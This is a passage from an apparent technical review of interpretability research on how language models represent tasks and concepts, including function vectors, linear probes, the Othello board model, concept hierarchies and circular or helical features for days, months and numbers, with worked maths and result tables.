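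A function vector can also pass the usual tests while encoding the wrong task. *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, a post on LessWrong, describes vectors for moving a month forward by *k* months in Llama 3.2 3B. When the examples used only September to December, the vector was almost identical across separate samples of prompts, and it raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. But 95% of the model's answers were a month next to the one in the question, regardless of *k*. Accuracy rose because a neighbouring month is sometimes correct. The model had learned the intended task from the same examples, so the extraction method failed to capture it.

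### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an activation task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) define a matrix W proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, and the answer to a new input x is Wx. Blending the examples into one pair, (a, b), leaves W = baᵀ, so that

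Wx = (a · x) b.

Every answer is now a multiple of b. If W sends x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice returns x only if c² = 1, so y must equal x or −x. One vector should therefore fail on most tasks that require mapping in both directions.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B. The task vector for capitalizing letters was 91% accurate, and the one for the reverse was 99% accurate. When the task was to switch each letter's case, accuracy was 55% with a task vector and 100% with examples in the prompt. The model usually gave the right letter but not the right case. Antonyms were an exception, at 73% with a task vector and 83% with examples, which fits the case y = −x.

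But the theory can't be literally true of a large model, because if every answer were a multiple of b, a task vector couldn't map different countries to different capitals either. The model's weights already link countries to capitals, and the vector only has to select that link. To switch case, the vector has to select one of two links depending on the input.

A single task vector can also fail on composite tasks. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, had Llama 3 8B extract a car's colour, city and model from an advertisement and write them in a fixed format. With a single task vector, the average probability of the correct token was about 0.17, the same as with no intervention. Injecting a separate activation before each part of the answer raised it to 0.72. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) finds that representations of the parts of some composite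 tasks form at different layers.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found similar limits in three sizes of Gemma 3. When a prompt combined several tasks, transplanting the activation before the answer transferred only the first task. On tasks such as counting the fruits in a list of three words, transplants recovered less than half of the accuracy the models had with 32 examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that these tasks need intermediate steps that the model doesn't condense into one activation. Neither kind of failure refutes the linear representation hypothesis, because the model could still store each part along a direction, at different positions or layers.

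### Vectors trained instead of extracted

A task vector may also fail because the extraction method is poor. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) use gradient descent to train a vector that makes the model answer correctly when added to the activation. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks. Vectors extracted by either Hendel's or Todd's method averaged about 37%, and putting eight examples in the prompt instead gave slightly under 80%.

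This shows that a suitable vector exists, but not that the model forms one when it reads examples. Training can produce any vector that gives the right output, and the resulting vectors partly reflect which answers are allowed. For example, a vector trained on one true-or-false task scored 46% on another task with the same two labels, and almost zero on tasks with different labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the vector's effect passes through later layers. Using a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, they fitted a matrix that predicts how adding the vector at an earlier layer changes the last layer. A new vector built from this matrix worked about as well as the original at most layers, so the effect was largely linear. Todd and colleagues had inferred the opposite because function vectors stop working in late layers. But trained vectors still work there to some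 extent, so the extracted ones may fail partly because their format is wrong for those layers. The film review task has only two labels, however. If the effect were equally linear for naming capitals, the vector would change the score of "Nairobi" by the same amount after "Kenya" as after "Peru". The choice between capitals would then have to come from what the activation already contained.

### Reading a task and triggering it

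Li and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrates. The probes were almost perfect at every formatting token tested, including the "Q" before each question. Yet for most tasks, only transplanting the activation from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task. A linear probe can therefore identify a task at positions where transplanting the activation has almost no effect on behaviour.

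In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed vectors from the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without examples, for 12 tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding the vector produced correct answers even though the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. In only three combinations did the logit lens find the answer when adding the vector failed to produce it. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, and no method recovered it in the other five.

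Billa and Nadaf measured different effects, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Billa's finding that the logit lens predicts where steering works. Billa measured whether a vector raises the probability of one chosen token, whereas Nadaf's vectors make the model perform a task whose answer changes with the input. Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Nadaf checked whether the answer ("Nairobi") was readable, not the task ("name the capital"), so a task could still have a readable direction in the early layers even if the model had not yet computed the answer.

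## Why would a network store concepts linearly, and does it?

Steering and function vectors show that some features behave linearly, but they don't explain why training would produce such features. Researchers have looked for the cause in the output layer, in the matrices that later layers use to read the residual stream, and in the statistics of the training text.

### The output layer and gradient descent

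In the last layer, the log-odds between two tokens depend linearly on the activation, as its dot product with the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study how training affects those differences. They simplify language to a set of yes/no concepts, with a separate token for each combination of values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". Every context and token has its own freely adjustable vector, so the theory doesn't depend on attention or MLPs.

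Their first theorem covers contexts that leave gender open. Let Δ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender. Suppose the model assigns the same log-odds to "female" over "male" in all of these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Then the dot product of Δ with a context's activation has the same value for every pair and every such context. The Δ of "king" and "queen" can therefore differ from the Δ of "man" and "woman" only in directions orthogonal to all these activations. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but it fails in real text. For example, "The nurse said that" and "The bishop said that" both leave gender open, but the odds of "female" over "male" are very different.

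The second argument doesn't need this condition and uses contexts that determine gender. In those contexts the wrong gender has probability zero, which a softmax can approach only if the dot products grow without limit. Learning Δ is then equivalent to training a classifier to separate "female" contexts from "male" ones. Gradient descent on the classifier's loss converges to the direction with the widest margin, which depends on the contexts rather than the pair of tokens.

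Suppose a "female" context has the activation (1, 0), a "male" context has (0, −1), and Δ = (a, b). The loss is e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ. If gradient descent takes very small steps from a starting point (a₀, b₀), then after time t

Δ = (ln(t + exp a₀), ln(t + exp b₀)).

A pair that starts at (0, 0) moves along (1, 1) from the start. A pair that starts at (3, −1) has a cosine of 0.45 with (1, 1) at first, 0.98 at t = 10 and over 0.999 at t = 100. The second pair approaches the same direction as the first because the growing terms become much larger than its starting values.

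Jiang and colleagues prove this alignment for fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between the two contexts also aligns with Δ. The network would then read and write the concept along the same direction. But the theorems cover a simplified loss with one concept and two contexts, and the alignment is perfect only in the limit of infinite training.

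In simulations with three to seven concepts, the full training problem gave nearly the same result. Differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.997, even with random dependencies among the concepts. In LLaMA-2 7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with related token differences than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

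Like Park and colleagues' formalisation, the theory covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that this is also where researchers have most often found nonlinear representations. Something else must explain the clearer linear structure in the middle layers.

### Reading through linear maps

Attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream through matrices, so they need little computation to use features stored along directions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) quotes this informal argument from earlier work. Because the argument is about saving computation, it supports a tendency toward linear storage but allows exceptions.

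In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger claim that the architecture requires linear structure. They consider two linear interfaces, the unembedding matrix and the pair of matrices an attention head uses to copy information between token positions. They call a feature "communicable" if it has the same value in at least two contexts and if a single weighted sum of an interface's outputs gives its value in every context. Because the interface is linear, this sum equals a dot product w · h, where h is the activation and w is the same vector in every context. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations have the same dot product with w, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that does not change with the context.

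The proof is short because the definition of "communicable" already includes linear decodability, which is most of what needs explaining. The theorem also covers only reading concepts from activations. The curve (x, x²) from the earlier example satisfies the theorem's conditions even though it violates additivity.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, and replaced the linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe succeeded too. So training without a linear output layer only sometimes finds a linearly readable solution. A model with a linear output layer can output the answer only if it is linearly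 readable at the last layer, so this result is also weak evidence about the middle layers.

Saurez and colleagues offer some evidence from inside the model. They took the vector for a word such as "France" from an attention head and used it, without further training, to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best head was right 83% of the time for five countries, 84% for six kinds of animal and 52% for six emotions. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many heads. The theory also doesn't cover how a head's attention is distributed across positions. That distribution depends on products of two activations, so features that affect only this step need not have a fixed direction.

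Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because a linear map can work for one relation and fail for another in the same model. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used a single linear map to predict the activation for an object, such as a capital, from the activation for its subject. This worked for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations well. Later work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B found that such maps tend to work when the two names often occur together in the training text. Nobody has yet established whether this frequent co-occurrence is the cause.

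### The Othello board

The best-known apparent exception to linear storage came from a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The rate was 0.02% for a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so memorised games can't explain the result.

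To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27–29% error on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of neurons was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Much of that accuracy must have come from the trained model, rather than from the probe working out the board from the moves, because the same probe had an error of about 25% on the random network. The researchers also altered activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it seemed to store and use the board in a nonlinear form.

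In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model with the relative labels "mine", for the discs of the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's.

| Method | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
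| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so the (m, t) pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give black, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) give white. No straight line separates those two groups. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even if the model stores both m and t along directions, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

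The relative labels also suit the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own, and with these labels the same rule works for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes the same point and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a probe vector, such as "mine" for one square, at every layer. They counted illegal moves among the model's top predictions, plus legal moves missing from them, as errors, judging legality by the edited board. Probe vectors are often poor steering vectors, but adding these reduced the average from 2.72 errors without an edit to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier gradient method. Erasing a disc with the "empty" vector left an average of 0.02 errors.

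The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough to identify legal moves once few squares are empty.

An apparent nonlinearity can therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong feature. But if researchers could keep relabelling features until a linear probe worked, no counterexample could count against the linear representation hypothesis. The Othello relabelling is supported by more than probe accuracy. The rules of the game give a reason for it, the vectors change the model's moves as predicted, and some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. Even so, a linear probe would still fail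 for someone who wanted to monitor a disc's colour without knowing whose turn it was.

### Concept hierarchies in language models

In Othello, researchers can compare a model's activations with the known state of the board. Concept hierarchies allow a similar comparison for ordinary language, because reference lists place Tokyo in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only items whose parent the model could identify in a multiple-choice question.

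Their method estimates how the activation for a parent, such as "Japan", depends on the earlier activation for its child, such as "Tokyo", in prompts like "Tokyo is part of". It averages the derivatives of this relationship over many examples to get one linear map. An approximate inverse of the map then converts the parent's activation into a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of the child's activations. To check whether the map generalised, the researchers fitted it on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on places in Asia and Africa. They split the other hierarchies in the same way.

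The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains. Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction gives the largest dot product. In the causal test, the researchers subtract one parent's direction and add another's at every layer, for example to move Paris from France to Germany. The test succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

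| Method | Accuracy | Causal success |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| One linear map for all domains and levels | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One map per domain | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One map per domain and level | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Across models and domains, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98, but causal success ranged only from 0.12 to 0.75. In the largest Qwen model, reading the parents of organisms had an accuracy of 0.80, but changing them had a causal success of only 0.12.

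Both measures peaked when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 4,096 in this model's activations. That subspace is low-dimensional, but much larger than a single direction for "hierarchy". The subspace also differs between domains. A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but editing with it worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The subspaces still have a similar internal structure. On a measure of how points cluster and form loops, the average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and either random vectors or text with no hierarchy.

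Sakata and colleagues also edited only the direct parent of a place and asked the model about its higher ancestors. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. When all three levels should have changed, the direct parent changed in 30% of cases, the next level in 56% and the highest in 63%. A simple reading is that the direction for "part of Morocco" includes a component for Africa. If the model instead worked up the hierarchy one step at a time, one would expect the success rate to fall with each step.

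### Geometry that appears where it should not

Some reported structure would appear even if the model had learned nothing. In their 2025 paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues derived two predictions for unembedding vectors. The step from a general concept to a specific one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", should be perpendicular to the vector for the general concept. The members of a category should form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. They reported both patterns in Gemma and Llama 3.

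*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reproduced the patterns in cases where they should be absent. Vectors for joy were at right angles to the vector for sadness, although one would expect vectors for opposite emotions to point in opposite directions. The patterns also appeared with categories of unrelated objects and with an unembedding matrix of random numbers.

Part of the reason is whitening, the rescaling behind Park and colleagues' inner product, which pushes the token vectors towards right angles with one another. High dimension does the rest. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction. Three arbitrary tokens are enough to see the consequence. Give them perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1, and let the vector for a made-up category be their average, p = (a + b + c)/3. Then

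p · (a − p) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

so the step from the category to its member is exactly at right angles to the category. The polytopes are no more surprising, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

One proposed control replaces the true parent with a random one and shows that the right angle disappears. Lee and colleagues explain that this doesn't answer the objection, because a random parent r is almost perpendicular to the child v, so r · (v − r) is about −|r|², which is never zero. The made-up category also passes this control, since replacing p with another arbitrary category, built from three more perpendicular vectors, changes the cosine from 0 to −0.5.

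A useful control must keep the vectors and destroy only their relation to the concepts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, do this by randomly reassigning the vectors to the words. They first observe that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, occur together more often in text. This excess co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words. If it depends only on that distance, swapping the plant and animal branches of a symmetric tree leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged. The table's main components can then be chosen so that each has either the same values on two such branches or values of opposite sign. Nava and Wyart prove that, after a component that varies only with depth in the tree, the leading components separate broad categories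 before finer ones, such as plants from animals before birds from fish.

They tested this order on thousands of 15-word trees. In both word2vec embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading components matched the prediction much better than after the random reassignment, with or without whitening. Random vectors would not be expected to put broad distinctions first, so this pattern reflects something the model learned. But the same co-occurrence model also reproduces the right angles between parents and children. Nava and Wyart conclude that word statistics alone can produce the geometry, without a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

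The objection applies less to the study by Sakata and colleagues, because it tests predictions and interventions rather than angles. Its two explicit controls are fairly weak. Accuracy fell below 0.02 when they shuffled the parent labels at test time, but any accurate classifier would score poorly on shuffled labels. Random directions of the same length almost never changed the parent (0.0014, against 0.56), but random directions are easy to beat. The results on held-out branches and the edits with maps from the wrong domain are better evidence. A map fitted on Europe cannot have memorised the countries of Asia. The wrong-domain edits failed, which shows that a direction found by the same procedure must also come from the right part of the hierarchy to work.

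## What do networks store that no single direction captures?

Concept hierarchies take up many dimensions, but linear probes can still read them. Features represented as circles or curves depart further from the idea of one direction per concept. Researchers have found such features in large language models, and experiments show that the models use at least some of them. The clearest example of a code that linear probes cannot read comes from small recurrent networks trained on an artificial task.

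### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Each day is about 51.4 degrees after the one before, so Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). A researcher might make a steering vector for "one day later" by subtracting Monday from Tuesday, which gives (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Thursday should give Friday, but with unrounded values the result is (−1.28, 1.22), at an angle of 136 degrees and a distance of 1.76 from the centre. The nearest day is still Thursday, at 154 degrees, and the activation has turned towards Wednesday instead of Friday. Averaging the steps between all seven pairs of neighbouring days doesn't help, because the steps sum to zero.

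Rotating the circle by 51.4 degrees turns each day into the next, so Thursday becomes Friday. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix, so "one day later" is a linear map, even though no single vector represents it. Single directions don't capture the order of the days, but they can still identify each day. The score along Tuesday's direction, for example, is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day.

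Engels and colleagues found such circles with an automated search. They call a feature irreducible if it doesn't split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so they measure two quantities for each two-dimensional set of points:

- The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations of the axes.
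- The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line.

An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates. An SAE could rebuild a circle from two directions, but it would need both for almost every point. The sparsity penalty instead favors learning many directions around the circle and using only a few at a time. These directions have high cosine similarities, so the researchers grouped SAE directions by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two indices. The search also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, but few other shapes they could interpret. They don't know whether such features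 are rare or the search missed them.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 prompts about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then located the circle in the activation at the day's name, moved the activation to another day's point on it, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circle for days but got only 8 of the 49 day prompts right, so having the circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

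### What the circle is used for

The interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify the day mentioned in the prompt, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

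They tested this by copying part of the layer 18 activation from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such transfers worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without any copying. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. The model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong, as with "twenty months after October". A circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

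A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

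Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering halfway around the circle to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A step of the same length outside the circle's plane, based on the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store the time of day along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the plane.

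Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre along one day's radius, not around the circle towards the other day. This fits Chris Olah's suggestion that the angle could represent the day and the distance from the centre its intensity.

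*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* had found that steering around the circle changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes only when they steered near the output, at layer 28. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Some of the effect arises because the names of the days are among the possible output tokens. Days are also discrete, so the conclusion may not apply to colours or temperatures.

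### Presence coding and value coding

If a model doesn't rotate the circle, the circle must form for another reason. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced a similar circle in a much simpler system. They listed which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained an autoencoder to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the autoencoder arranged the twelve months in a circle that reflects this pattern.

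Here, overlap between directions helps the autoencoder reconstruct words that occur together, although overlap is usually treated as interference. When "December" and "Christmas" both occur in a passage, their overlap makes "Christmas" easier to reconstruct. If all twelve months occur, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel. When Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder enough dimensions, it placed the months nearly at right angles and the circle disappeared.

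In presence coding, a feature is a yes/no property, such as "the passage contains the word January", that a linear classifier can detect. Related features need not form any particular shape. A circle appears only because the features are correlated and the network has limited space to represent them.

A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function of the activation can recover, such as a longitude or the sine of an angle. Plotting two such numbers against each other can produce a map or a circle, even when the inputs are uncorrelated and the network has ample capacity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once. Linear probes on the network's representations predicted the map positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the subspace that contained the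 coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only that subspace reduced it to 22%, about what guessing among four directions would give.

The distinction affects whether we should expect points between the known ones to mean anything. A point between Seattle and Denver on the network's map corresponds to a real location, but a point between two presence-coding features may not mean anything. The seven spokes in Llama look more like presence coding. But Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the distinction only in toy systems and leave open how to separate the two kinds in realistic models.

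### Numbers on a helix

Numbers in language models look more like value coding. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They model the activation for a number *a* as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix with nine columns. The first term places numbers along a line, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line plus one circle would trace an ordinary helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

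The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, at 36 degrees per unit. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The term with T = 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. This term makes parity linearly readable, whereas no single threshold could separate odd from even if numbers lay on a line.

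The activation follows a curve as *a* increases, but it is also a weighted sum of nine fixed vectors if one treats the nine functions of *a* as the features. Whether the representation counts as linear depends on how the researcher defines the features, as with the Othello board.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a wrong number's activation with the fitted helix for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's logit at the best layer. For comparison, it also gives results for the whole original activation, its top nine principal components, and a polynomial in *a* with the same number of terms.

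| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so the activation probably contains further structure. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility.

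Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining their angles, as in the example with 7 and 5. They found components in GPT-J that take in the helices for *a* and *b* and produce the one for *a* + *b*, but couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. Feucht and colleagues found circles with the same periods, and a few other periods, in Llama's sums for months, days and hours. They traced most of layer 18's calculation to 28 neurons. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

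The shape of a representation doesn't show which part of it a model uses in a given calculation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen2.5 7B picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations lie on a curve, but the model compares the numbers using one direction for the first and another for the second. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two directions span a plane. A straight line in that plane separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is. Moving the activation within this plane, which is 2 of the model's 3,584 dimensions, changed the answer as predicted.

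### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a language model that uses a curve. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input consists only of tokens.

The model's average activations for values of this count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't imply that the model stores a quantity along a single direction. Similarly, a linear probe can recover x exactly from points on the curve (x, x²), even though the curve spans two dimensions.

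Gurnee and colleagues also used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find ten directions that respond to different ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. Two are usually active at once, and blending neighbouring directions reproduces the curve closely. One can therefore describe the activation either as a sum of ten features or as a position on one curve. The ten-feature description keeps additivity but splits one quantity into many pieces and makes the calculation harder to follow.

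Interventions confirm that the model uses this subspace. In one prompt, the researchers replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line, even though they altered only the subspace's six dimensions. Removing the subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

One reason for the curve is that the model needs to distinguish neighbouring counts. Placing 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would make some activations very long, and the model rescales activations before each layer uses them. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart while all the activations have similar lengths.

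The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line's width. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, a count of 40 on a 45-character line would give 1,800, and a count of 60 on a 100-character line would give 6,000, although the second line has more space left. If both are instead angles, at 2 degrees per character, a head can rotate the count by 10 degrees before taking the dot product. With five characters left, the angles then match and the result is cos 0° = 1. With 40 left, it is cos 70° = 0.34.

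Claude's attention heads perform a similar rotation on the real curve. Several heads use different offsets, and together they precisely estimate the space left on the line. For a later step of the same task, the model uses a nearly linear code instead of a curve. Near the end of the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

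It isn't clear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curves for several continuous concepts, and smooth changes when steering between their values. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that activations for stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2 lie on a sphere that matches their positions in the sky.

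### A feature with no difference of means

Linear probes can read the character count quite well despite the curve. They can also fail on a feature that is very simple to compute. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the feature is "the signs agree":

| Activation | Signs agree? | Product of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | yes | 1 |
| (1, −1) | no | −1 |
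| (−1, 1) | no | −1 |

The first two activations average to (0, 0), and so do the last two, so the difference of means is zero and collecting more examples will not help. A linear threshold can get at most three of the four right, for example by answering "yes" only when the coordinates add up to more than 1. This is consistent with EleutherAI's result that no linear reader beats a constant guess when the means are equal, because that result is about convex losses rather than accuracy. Multiplying the coordinates gives the right answer for all four activations.

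One layer of neurons can turn this feature into a direction. For coordinates x and y, one neuron computes x + y and another computes −x − y, and both replace negative results with zero. Their outputs sum to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they don't. A researcher who finds no direction for the feature at one layer may therefore find one at the next.

The colour of a disc in the Othello model has the same structure, and the problem there was the choice of feature. An undetected combination counts against the linear representation hypothesis only if the model uses that combination at that layer.

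### Storing a sequence by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code in which features have no separate subspaces. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector.

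The smallest networks store a token's position by its magnitude. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence B, A, C becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 1).

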